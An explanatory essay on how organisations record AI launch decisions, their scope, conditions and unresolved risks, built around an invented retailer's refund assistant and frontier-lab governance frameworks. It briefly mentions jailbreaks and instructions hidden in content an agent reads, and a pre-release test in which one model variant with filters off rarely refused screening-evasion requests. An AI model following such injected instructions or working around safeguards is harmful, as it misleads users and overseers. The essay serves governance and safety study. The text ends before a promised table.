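# Recording AI launch decisions, their conditions and their unresolved risks

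## What a launch decision record is

A launch decision record is a short document that an organisation writes when it lets an AI system advance to the next stage, such as from testing to a pilot or from a pilot to general release. In it, the people responsible record what they decided, why, what limits they set and what they left unresolved. Most of its readers, who include new staff, auditors, regulators and sometimes customers, did not take part in the decision.

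In an invented example, a furniture retailer holds a meeting in March about a customer-service assistant, which runs on a language model rented from a supplier. Afterwards, somebody changes a field in the project tracker to "approved for pilot". By September the assistant serves customers in three countries, runs on a newer version of the model and can issue refunds without human sign-off. It promises one customer a refund that the shop's terms do not allow. The customer complains, and the head of customer service tries to find out what the company had approved. The test scores are still on file, but nobody can say what "approved" covered. The product manager remembers a limit of fifty pounds on refunds, the lawyer remembers ruling refunds out altogether, and the person who chaired the meeting has left.

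*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes this kind of loss in general terms. Organisations usually keep the material that went into a decision and the resulting status, but they less often record which rule somebody applied, to what material, and with what limits. Later readers then have only the status word, and they read it too broadly.

A launch is any step that gives an AI system more users, more powers or a new setting, including use inside the developer's own company. The retailer therefore launched its assistant at least three times: when it began the pilot, when it opened the service to two more countries, and when it let the assistant pay out money. Only the pilot had a launch review, the meeting or procedure for deciding whether a launch can go ahead.

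The definition has to be this wide because many launches do not look like launches. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside can. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders know far less about how companies make those internal decisions than about public releases, and that some researchers suspect the governance for them is largely absent. There are also too many launches to rely on memory instead of written records. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. The company also supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses.

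### Where in the process the record is made

Organisations name the stages of a launch differently, but the order is fairly constant. A team proposes a use, identifies what could go wrong, tests for it, adds safeguards, and submits the results for review. Someone then decides whether to launch the system, and if it launches, someone monitors it.

Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork shows the path with a real product. Cowork is an AI agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and carries out other tasks in a user's work account. Reviewers and the company's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) identified the main risks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a system's safeguards, and instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. The developers ran custom tests for these risks and made the agent ask for explicit approval before it sends or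 changes anything, unless the user has already given permission in the original request. Microsoft first launched Cowork through its Frontier programme in late March 2026, then spent the following months collecting feedback and checking that the safeguards worked in real use. The second launch, to customers generally in June, relied on this later evidence.

In the middle of the path, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, risk managers compare the risk they have found with criteria that the organisation set beforehand. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and assess again, and they consider release only once the risk is acceptable. *Manage*, part of the guidance that accompanies the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, treats that decision as a separate step. It calls for a determination of whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment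 should proceed. The launch decision record belongs at this point, after the reviewers have given their advice and before the system reaches anyone new.

A launch decision record has to state the final decision, because the people who make it may not be the people who advise on it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group that reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership may approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. If leadership rejected a recommendation, a record containing only that recommendation would mislead readers and leave out the reasons they would most want to know.

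Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a similar sequence. Internal experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Under the policy, later Risk Reports also review certain decisions to deploy models internally, explaining how the company made them and whether they still appear reasonable given what has emerged since. This review depends on someone having written down the reasons at the time. Brandes notes that a record written later may be accurate, but readers cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

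After launch, the people monitoring the system use the record to see what to look for. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For the retailer, an obvious condition to record would have been a new version of the supplier's model.

### What the neighbouring documents preserve

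The retailer had plenty of paperwork. Any organisation that tests an AI system before launching it produces several documents that overlap with a launch decision record, but even together they do not replace one.

| Document | What it preserves | What it does not preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | How one version performed on particular tests | Whether anyone judged that good enough, and for which use |
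| Risk register (a running list of known risks, their owners and their treatment) | The risks as the organisation sees them today | How those risks looked on the day of approval |
| Safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting) | The developer's argument | Whether the decider accepted it, and on what terms |
| System card (a developer's published report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards) | What the developer chose to tell the public | Often, who approved the launch and who objected |
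| Meeting minutes | What people raised and decided at one meeting | A single account of grounds and limits that a stranger can use |
| Approval status | That the answer was yes | What the yes covered |

The safety case comes closest to a decision record, since it contains reasoning as well as evidence. Brandes distinguishes them by saying that a developer writes a safety case about a system, while a decider writes a decision record about a decision. The decision may not follow directly from the safety case's argument. A board may find the argument sound and still allow only a tenth of the users that the developer asked for, or find it weak and allow a small pilot to get better evidence. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, that they lose value where risks are numerous or hard to model, and that relying on them may create a false sense of safety.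 A decider who writes only "see safety case" as the grounds for a decision takes on those weaknesses without mentioning them.

System cards have a different audience from launch decision records. OpenAI documents its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes details of them in system cards when a model launches. Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than most published documents because the company commits to explaining in them whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. But it publishes these reports every three to six months, and they cover all its publicly deployed models, so a reader may have to piece together why Anthropic released a particular model to a particular group of users on a particular date.

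People keep risk registers up to date, so earlier assessments can be lost. An entry that read "high, no fix yet" in March may read "medium, monitored" in September, and unless somebody saved the March version, nobody can show what the reviewers had in front of them. NIST recommends documenting the risks that remain after treatment and marking which of them the organisation has accepted, transferred or done little about. A launch decision record can cite the register entry as it stood on the day of the decision. If the entry is marked "accepted", the record also needs to name who accepted the risk.

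An organisation should keep both a launch decision record and the minutes of the meetings where the launch was discussed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists unredacted minutes of board and risk committees among the evidence that auditors should examine, because they contain the deliberations and challenges as well as the outcome. Auditors need to find out whether any deployment went ahead despite documented safety concerns or dissenting views, and the minutes may include an objection that the launch decision record omits. Minutes are a poor substitute for the record, though, because one meeting may deal with six products and a single launch may take three meetings, which leaves the reader to piece the decision together.

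The approval status is the shortest of these documents and causes the most damage. Brandes gives an invented example from advertising. A campaign team asks to use a photograph on a web page and in paid social media. The reviewers allow only the web page, in three countries, for six months, with the image unaltered, because the licence and the model's consent cover nothing more. If the image library then shows only the word "released", the next designer who finds the photograph will reasonably assume that any use is allowed. The retailer's tracker also left out the limits on what had been approved.

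### Two older formats and what a launch adds

In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, a way of recording deliberation in planning and policy. As Brandes summarises the method, participants record the issues that come up, the positions people take, and the arguments for and against each position. At the retailer, one issue would have been whether the assistant may give refunds. The positions would have been "never", "up to fifty pounds" and "whenever the terms allow it", with the arguments for and against listed under each. In September, this record would have shown why the product manager and the lawyer remembered different things. But the retailer needed to know which position was chosen, and the arguments alone would not have shown that.

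The architecture decision record puts the decision at the centre. Michael Nygard proposed it for software teams in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post that follows its own format. Each record covers one significant decision and has five parts:

- a title, which is a short noun phrase;
- the context, meaning the technical, political and social pressures on the decision, in neutral language;
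- the decision itself, in full sentences that begin "We will";
- a status, such as proposed or accepted, which changes if a later record replaces this one;
- the consequences, including the unwelcome ones.

The whole record should fit on one or two pages, on the theory that nobody reads large documents or keeps them current. Nygard's evidence was modest. He had used the records for about three months on a few projects, with six to ten developers, all of whom said they appreciated the context. *Architecture Decision Record* credits Nygard with the term but not the idea of a decision log, and suggests that short decision records are worth considering outside software too.

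An architecture decision record would have prevented most of the retailer's trouble. Its context section would have included the test scores and the weekend queues at the call centre. The decision might have read "We will let the assistant answer delivery questions from British customers", and the consequences would have included staff still having to handle every refund. Such a page takes perhaps half an hour to write, and not every change needs one. Brandes's test is whether anything was unsettled. An ordinary log entry is enough if nobody disagreed, the evidence was complete and an agreed rule gave the answer.

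But a launch differs from a choice of database in ways the software format doesn't cover. The first gap is authority. In Nygard's format, a decision becomes "accepted" once the project's stakeholders agree, and the same team can change its mind next month. A launch commits the whole organisation, so a reader needs to know who approved it and what gave them the authority to. The format also has no field for limits. Brandes finds no place in it, or in issue-based information systems, to record the scope of a status or what the status does not establish. Guides to running organisations do a little better. Sociocracy 3.0, for instance, advises anyone recording a policy to include at least who is responsible for what, a review date and the measures to monitor.

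A launch decision can also harm people outside the team. Cognitect's format records consequences that affect "the team and project in the future", while NIST asks organisations to document the remaining risks to the organisations that acquire an AI system and to the people who use it. The retailer's customers were not at the March meeting, and a format designed for a team's own choices does not prompt the writer to consider them.

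People outside the room also need somewhere to send an objection, whereas a software team can usually settle one in conversation. In Brandes's photograph example, the licensor and the person in the picture can write to a named rights desk, colleagues can request a new review, and publication stops while a rights holder's challenge is open. Brandes includes these additions in ten questions that a decision record must answer, but notes that there is no evidence yet that organisations would adopt such records or decide better with them. The case for the extra fields rests on what a later reader could not do without them. At the retailer, the route for objections could have been as simple as an address for customers and a named manager for staff, who could switch off the assistant's refunds until somebody had looked into the complaint.

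## Why unrecorded decisions are argued again

Suppose the furniture retailer switches off refunds after the complaint and calls a second launch review in October to decide whether to bring them back. Of the eight people who attend, only the product manager and the lawyer were at the March meeting, and they remember it differently. The group spends two hours on refunds and reaches roughly the same conclusion as the March meeting, but nobody can say whether they have changed anything.

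### How the October meeting goes wrong

Six of the eight are new, so they ask why refunds should have a limit at all. It's a sensible question, but the chair who could have answered it has left the company. The group has to work out an answer from scratch, and may well reach one that differs from the original.

Reviewers also change when companies reorganise, even if nobody resigns. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The reporting gives no reason to think that OpenAI lost any records, but a reviewer with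 a question about an old biological risk assessment might now have to ask someone new.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in 2026 that the company told her in late 2024 that it would dissolve the team. According to the court report in Piedmont Exedra, team members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell left because she saw none that offered the work she wanted.

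Even when someone has recorded the reasons for a decision, the next reviewers may not see them. Collibra sells software for tracking AI systems from idea to deployment. According to its *Working with decision records and decision gates*, decision records do not carry forward when a system advances to its next stage. Users can go back to the earlier stage to read them, but a new reviewer has to know they exist.

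At the retailer, the group spends the first half hour arguing about whether refunds were already "approved" or still need a decision. The product manager thinks the company settled the matter in March, because it approved the pilot and the pilot plan mentioned refunds. The lawyer thinks nobody has ever approved them. Brandes describes a similar problem in data labelling, where reviewers mark a disputed item in a dataset as "accepted" and later users take that to mean "true", though the reviewers may have meant only that most of the annotators agreed.

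Next, a security engineer asks whether a customer could trick the assistant by pasting instructions into a complaint. Nobody knows if the March group considered this. The engineer should ask for a test if the risk never came up, read the existing test if the supplier produced a convincing one, or, if the chair overruled the objection to keep to the schedule, find out why the chair thought the risk worth taking. Without a record of which happened, the only safe course is to assess the risk again from the beginning.

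The product manager and the lawyer may both be honest about what they remember from March, even though their memories conflict. Suppose the chair closed the discussion with "refunds within sensible limits". The product manager had just proposed fifty pounds and took that to be the limit. The lawyer had just explained that the shop's terms did not provide for automated refunds, and took the limit to be zero until somebody rewrote them. Both agreed to the phrase because each thought they had won. A compromise like this postpones the disagreement, usually to a worse moment. If somebody had tried to write the decision down as a full sentence with a number in it, the disagreement would have come out in March, before the assistant had paid anyone.

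Finally, the operations manager reports that the assistant has made 9,000 refunds, 40 of them wrong. One reviewer finds this impressive and another finds it alarming, and they can't settle the disagreement because nobody said in March what error rate would be good enough. If the group had agreed to keep automated refunds as long as fewer than one in 200 went wrong, the assistant would have met the standard, since one in 200 would have been 45 errors. A reviewer could still have argued that the standard was too loose, but would have had to explain what had changed since March.

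### Memory after the outcome is known

The refund that went wrong also affects how people remember March. By October, several of them are sure the danger was obvious at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the classic experiments on it date from 1975.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a roughly 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups read the same text with a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened. This sentence was false for three of the four groups.

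Among the English-speaking students, those who had read no result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4% chance, against 21.3% among those who had read no result. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events and between 80 and 100 students each time. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

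Believing a result also changed which facts the students thought mattered. One sentence in the description said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, a group of Hebrew-speaking students who did not know the result gave it 4.28. Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. The same could happen to the retailer's reviewers. A test result that looked minor in March, such as two odd answers about refunds in a batch of five hundred, can look like an ignored warning in October.

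Telling people to disregard the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students learned a result and were then told to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that result were still 9.2 points too high on average, and the instruction did not reduce the error by a statistically significant amount. In a third, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the result, had answered. Those who had read a result overestimated by 8.7 points. Anyone who reviews a launch after an incident, even an auditor with no stake in it, faces the same problem, because trying to ignore the outcome doesn't restore the view people had before it.

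These experiments tested what people think they would have judged. A further study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth is closer to the retailer's position because it tested memory of real predictions. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, subjects estimated the probability of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. Fischhoff and Beyth could show this only because they had kept the original answers.

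Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized. The database classes the other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures, and the 2025 team concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. So it would be rash to tell a review committee that its memory is off by ten percentage points. But writing down a judgement when it is made takes little effort. If somebody had recorded in March why the group thought a wrongly promised refund was unlikely during the pilot, nobody would need to rely on memory in October.

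Fischhoff also notes that raising an estimate after the event can be reasonable, since an outcome may teach people how the world works. The retailer should consider automated refunds riskier after one has gone wrong. But the October group would be mistaken to assume that the March group already knew this. It would then blame its predecessors and learn less about why the tests missed the problem.

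### The dispute over what a safety board approved

A similar question arose on a larger scale at OpenAI, in a dispute over what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. The board was a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, set up to review new models and features before release. In 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an excerpt from her book on OpenAI that described the dispute.

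*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an excerpt summary published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The summary also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval and that Altman did not tell the directors. In a 2024 podcast reported by Silicon UK, Toner said more broadly that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions".

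The directors' distrust of Altman came up again in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial, but most of the reported testimony about safety approvals concerned a different model, GPT-4 Turbo. thezvi's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary strongly critical of Altman, draws on Hagey for the background. By that account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the joint board, and the company's head lawyer denied having said so. Murati gave a similar account under oath, testifying that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

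Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman told the court he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest, but their report contains no answer from him on the three GPT-4 enhancements. The jury rejected Musk's claims, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). However, the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original structure, so the jury didn't have to decide which features the joint board had approved.

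According to Hagey, the directors were mistaken about what the joint board had decided. Toner eventually found out, so somebody presumably had evidence of the real decision, but the directors had no way to check Altman's statement when he made it. A page listing the three enhancements and the joint board's decision on each would have been enough, if the directors had received it routinely. For GPT-4 Turbo, the legal department could have written one sentence stating whether the model needed a review and why. Neither document would have shown whether anyone meant to mislead, but they would have left people with less to argue about under oath in court years later.

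### How much evidence there is

Published disputes are a poor guide to how often arguments recur in ordinary reviews, because the public hears only about the dramatic ones. Software teams have recorded their reasons for longer than AI teams have, so they are the natural place to look for numbers. But Nygard's small trial of architecture decision records did not count arguments before and after teams adopted them. It suggests that people value such records when they have them, but does not show whether they argue less.

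Some direct evidence that reasons go missing comes from content moderation, a field unrelated to launches. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that remove a post or restrict an account must give the affected user a statement of reasons. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform. In 18, the platform had written nothing in its own words to explain why the item fell under the rule it cited. Only two addressed any of four further points, such as why the case had been open to doubt or how to challenge the result. The sample is small, and Brandes alone checked the coding, which was done by a language model. Still, these platforms had a legal duty to give reasons and a form to put them in, so a product team that has no such duty and is busy with its next release seems unlikely to do better.

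Record-keeping also changes how people behave. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, those who reported a change said it was mostly for the better, though some described colleagues falsifying records.

Evidence from AI launch reviews is scarcer still. Microsoft's count of its reviews doesn't show how many reopened questions that had already been settled, and Fischhoff's subjects were students reading about wars and therapy patients. The example of the retailer's October meeting is therefore only an argument about what is likely to happen when nobody writes the reasons down. A company that wants to know how often its own reviews repeat old arguments would have to measure it, perhaps by noting at each review which questions someone present thinks an earlier review had already answered.

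### What the repetition costs

A rough calculation shows what to measure. The October meeting used eight people for two hours on one question, or 16 hours of work. If the retailer holds four reviews a year and each goes back over three old questions, the total is

8 reviewers × 2 hours × 3 questions × 4 reviews = 192 hours a year.

Suppose that writing up each of those twelve questions takes half an hour, or 6 hours in total. Each of the eight reviewers then spends 45 minutes reading the earlier records before each of the four reviews, which adds 24 hours. The records would take 30 hours and save 162, provided that all twelve debates were true repeats and that reading the record ended each one.

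Neither assumption is realistic. If only a third of the debates are repeats, they take 64 hours, and the records save a net 34. If the records only halve the time spent on those repeats, the net saving falls to 2 hours, which is too small to be meaningful given how rough the inputs are. At 16 hours a debate, the retailer has to avoid two of the twelve to recover the time it spends on the records.

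Most of the time spent on records goes to reading them, so their length matters more than how long they take to write. If each reviewer needed an hour and a half before each review instead of 45 minutes, reading would take 48 hours and the total would rise to 54. The saving would then be only 10 hours if a third of the debates are repeats. Nygard's limit of one or two pages looks sensible on these numbers.

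The retailer's assistant also paid refunds for months under an approval that nobody could describe, which was a more serious loss than the hours spent arguing. Repeating a debate can still be useful. New reviewers who argue a question through may understand it better than those who read a summary, and they occasionally notice a mistake that the original group made.

### Repetition and reconsideration

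The October group had good reasons to discuss refunds. Since March, the assistant had moved to a newer version of the model, started serving customers in two more countries, and made a promise that the shop's terms did not allow. Discussing whether fifty pounds is still the right limit after these changes is new work, even if it sounds like the old argument.

If the product manager argued again that refunds save staff time, using the same estimate that the March group had weighed, that would be repetition. It would be more than repetition if someone could name something relevant that the earlier group did not have, or a mistake in its reasoning. Organisations can agree in advance which changes should reopen a question, but even applying this test informally requires knowing what information the earlier group had.

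When people don't know whether an argument has already been answered, they spend two hours on one that somebody answered in March, or they dismiss a new problem because "we've been through this". Dismissing a new problem is more dangerous, and a written record can encourage it if a chair cites the March record to end a discussion about a model that did not exist in March. The record should name the model version the group approved, so that the security engineer can point to it and ask for a new test.

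## Stating the decision, its grounds and its scope

If the retailer's October group had recorded its decision properly, the core of the record would have had eight fields: the question, the options, the evidence, the decision rule, the decision-maker, the outcome, its scope and end date, and what the approval does not establish. Conditions, unresolved risks and objections need separate fields, but nobody can write those well until the first eight are clear.

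### Filling in the eight fields

Filling in the evidence field changes the decision. The operations manager had told the meeting that 40 of 9,000 refunds were wrong, or one in 225. But the supplier replaced the model in August. The manager splits the log at that date and finds that the old model made 12 errors in 6,500 refunds, or one in 542, while the new one made 28 in 2,500, or one in 89. The combined figure doesn't match either model's error rate, and the shop can now use only the new model.

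For each field, the table gives a weak entry, like those people write at the end of a long meeting, and a better one that a reader unfamiliar with the decision could use.

| Field | Weak entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Assistant refunds | May the assistant pay refunds without a member of staff approving each one? |
| Options | Various options discussed | (a) Keep refunds off. (b) Let the assistant prepare refunds for staff to approve. (c) Restore automatic refunds up to £50. (d) Restore them wherever the shop's terms allow. We rejected (a) because weekend queues are long, and (c) and (d) because the current model failed the error limit. |
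| Evidence | Refund data looks good | Refund log, exported 9 October. Old model: 6,500 refunds, 12 wrong. Current model: 2,500 refunds, 28 wrong. Nobody has tested whether instructions pasted into a complaint can trigger a refund. |
| Rule | Error rate acceptable | Automatic refunds need fewer than one error in 200 on the model in use. We set this limit on 14 October, after seeing the combined total but before seeing the split. The current model made one error in 89. |
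| Decider | Agreed by the group | Joan Pritchard, head of customer service, under the board's delegation of 3 June, which covers how the shop repays customers. The launch review advised. |
| Outcome | Approved with limits | The assistant may prepare refunds. A member of staff approves each one before the shop pays it. Automatic refunds stay off. |
| Scope and end date | Pilot | Refunds up to £50, customers in Britain, supplier's model version 4.1, from 15 October to 31 January. The permission then lapses unless someone renews it. |
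| Not established | (blank) | That the assistant can safely pay refunds alone; that it may prepare them in the other two countries; that the March review approved refunds. |

The question must be answerable. If the entry names only a topic, such as "Assistant refunds", two people can leave the room having settled different questions, as the product manager and the lawyer did in March. The entry should also record what the team asked for, even if the reviewers grant less. In the photograph example from Brandes, the record includes both the campaign team's request for paid social media and the refusal, which shows that the reviewers considered the request.

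Each rejected option needs a reason, because people will propose it again, but one line is enough. The list should include leaving things as they are. If the retailer's record omits (c), somebody will suggest it in December as a new idea.

A launch record that cites a test of a model's refusals should give the safeguard configuration and the date as well as the model's name, which is often not enough to identify what was tested. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, assessed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that the variants tested shared one underlying model and differed only in their safeguards. One early variant, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI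 supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. Whether Astra refused these requests therefore depended on which configuration was tested, even within the same three weeks.

The rule field needs both the rule and how the decider applied it. It should also show when the organisation chose the rule, because people who have seen the results can pick a threshold that gives them the answer they want. The retailer's group had seen half the results and said so in its entry. A reader may still think a threshold of one in 200 is too lax, but can see that nobody chose it so that the new model would pass.

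On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes treating models as over a threshold when the company cannot rule out that they have crossed it, even without direct evidence that they have. By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests, and it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Both findings called for stricter safeguards, but a record that listed each one only as "Critical" would not show that the first rested on doubt and the second on evidence.

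The decider field should name a person, that person's post, and the document that gives the post its authority. "The group" is a poor entry because nobody can ask a group what it meant. If no such document exists, the organisation should fix that before it launches anything.

The outcome is what the decider allowed, and the scope is where, for whom, on which version and until when. People tend to conflate the two. Versions that launch together may still need separate entries. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated Astra "High" for its ability to speed up AI research but rated Sol lower. A scope of "GPT-6.2" would cover two models with different risk ratings. An end date means somebody has to ask for more time to extend a pilot, whereas a pilot without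 one continues until somebody objects, which is how the retailer's ran from March to September.

The last field works only if the writer thinks about how people will misread the approval. A general disclaimer such as "this approval does not guarantee safety" would fit any launch and helps nobody. The entry can be more specific, as one of Brandes's invented cases shows. Annotators disagree, two to one, about whether to label a product description "medical device", and a reviewer settles it under the dataset's labelling policy. The record then notes that the label does not establish that the product is a regulated medical device. Without that note, someone who later trains a model on the data might easily assume that it is one.

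### The ten questions and the removal test

Brandes derives a longer list from what a later reader may need to do with a decision. The reader may want to explain why the organisation gave something a status such as "approved", to bound the status by finding out what people may rely on it for, to re-derive the decision by working through it again, or to challenge it. Each of the ten questions on the list has to pass a removal test. If a record leaves one question blank but answers the other nine, and the reader can still do all four things, that question does not belong on the list.

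| Question | What the reader loses without the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What did someone claim or request, and who was it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound |
| 3. What material did the decider use? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| 5. Under which rule, and how did they apply it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
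| 6. What status resulted, where does it hold and for how long? | All four |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge |
| 9. Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-derive |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge |

The retailer's record illustrates the test. If the evidence field is blank, a new manager can still see that staff must approve refunds until 31 January, so the limits of the approval are still clear. But the manager cannot explain the decision, check the arithmetic or argue that the log was incomplete. If only the last field is blank, the manager can explain and check everything, but may still conclude that the March review had approved refunds.

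The eight fields leave four of the ten questions unanswered: why the matter was unsettled, what must stay true, whether someone could re-derive the decision, and how to challenge it. These are easy to forget. The official EU format for online platforms' statements of reasons has no place for any of them, as Brandes found. Four short lines complete the retailer's record:

- *Why it needed deciding:* The March notes do not show whether the pilot included refunds, and the model has changed since.
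- *What must stay true:* The supplier keeps version 4.1 in place, and the shop's refund terms do not change.
- *Repeating the decision:* Anyone can recount the errors from the log. The choice of one in 200 was a judgement.
- *Challenges:* Customers write to the complaints address. Staff go to the operations manager, who can stop refunds the same day.

Brandes requires only that the record be clear about whether anyone could repeat the decision, so a launch that rests on judgement, as most do, can still meet the requirement. In another invented case, a fixed rule marks a change in a clinical trial's registry entry for review if someone altered the trial's main outcome after enrolment began, unless the change was administrative. Two people who apply that rule to the same entries should agree, whereas two people choosing a tolerable error rate for refunds may not. A reader who knows that the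 error rate is a matter of judgement will not mistake a different answer for an error in arithmetic.

Brandes does not claim that ten is the only possible number of questions, and acknowledges writing them with an existing record format in mind, so their fit with that format is not evidence for them. The removal test also depends on the four uses it starts with. None of the ten questions covers rejected options, because a reader can explain, bound, re-derive and challenge the retailer's decision without knowing that anyone considered option (d). This omission is a reason to add a fifth use for launch records, telling whether a proposal is new.

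### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Two formats already in use for advanced AI models can be checked against the ten questions. One is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may follow to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about five to fifteen companies.

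Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer first sets criteria, including risk tiers, for the level of risk it would accept, and has to justify them. The developer then assesses the model against these criteria, at the latest before placing it on the EU market. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again under Measure 4.2. The developer also describes in advance whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to proceed, and by what process.

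Measure 7.2 is the part closest to a launch decision record. Under it, the developer explains in a report to the EU's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. The developer also describes the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and how it made the decision to proceed.

A safety margin is the gap between the result a developer requires in testing and the level of risk it could just tolerate. Suppose the retailer's new model had made 10 errors in 2,500 refunds, or one in 250, which is inside the limit of one in 200. A model whose true error rate was exactly one in 200 would average 12.5 errors in that many refunds, but about 30% of the time it would make 10 or fewer by luck. So passing with 10 errors is weak evidence that the model is good enough. If the retailer required six errors or fewer, a model right at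 the limit would pass only about 3% of the time. The record should give both the limit and the stricter figure for passing, because a later reviewer who sees only "six errors" will not know how much of the strictness was deliberate caution.

The margin also has to allow for errors that a larger sample would not fix. For example, OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

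### What OpenAI's procedure produces

The other format is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the framework, what the model can do is assessed separately from whether the safeguards are good enough.

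Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and may conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts.

For the second, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm and match each to safeguards, with evidence of how well those work. They also assess the remaining risk and note any important limitations in their information. The advisory group weighs this against the model's capabilities and against the risk that other companies' models already create. It then has three possible findings:

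- it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommends deployment;
- it needs further evaluation of how well the safeguards work;
- the safeguards are not sufficient, and it recommends stronger ones or different terms of deployment.

The third finding is useful to anyone designing a launch review because it requires the group to say what would change its mind. If the group only says "no", the product team has to guess what to bring next time.

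OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the group, and the group's decision and reasoning. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The promise of internal documentation does not mention the chief executive's reasons. OpenAI separately promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, and under the newer Frontier Governance Framework it documents why it considers the risks of the models covered by that framework acceptable. For a smaller deployment outside those commitments, an employee could find a full account of the group's advice but no record of why the company followed or rejected it.

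The table compares both formats with Brandes's questions.

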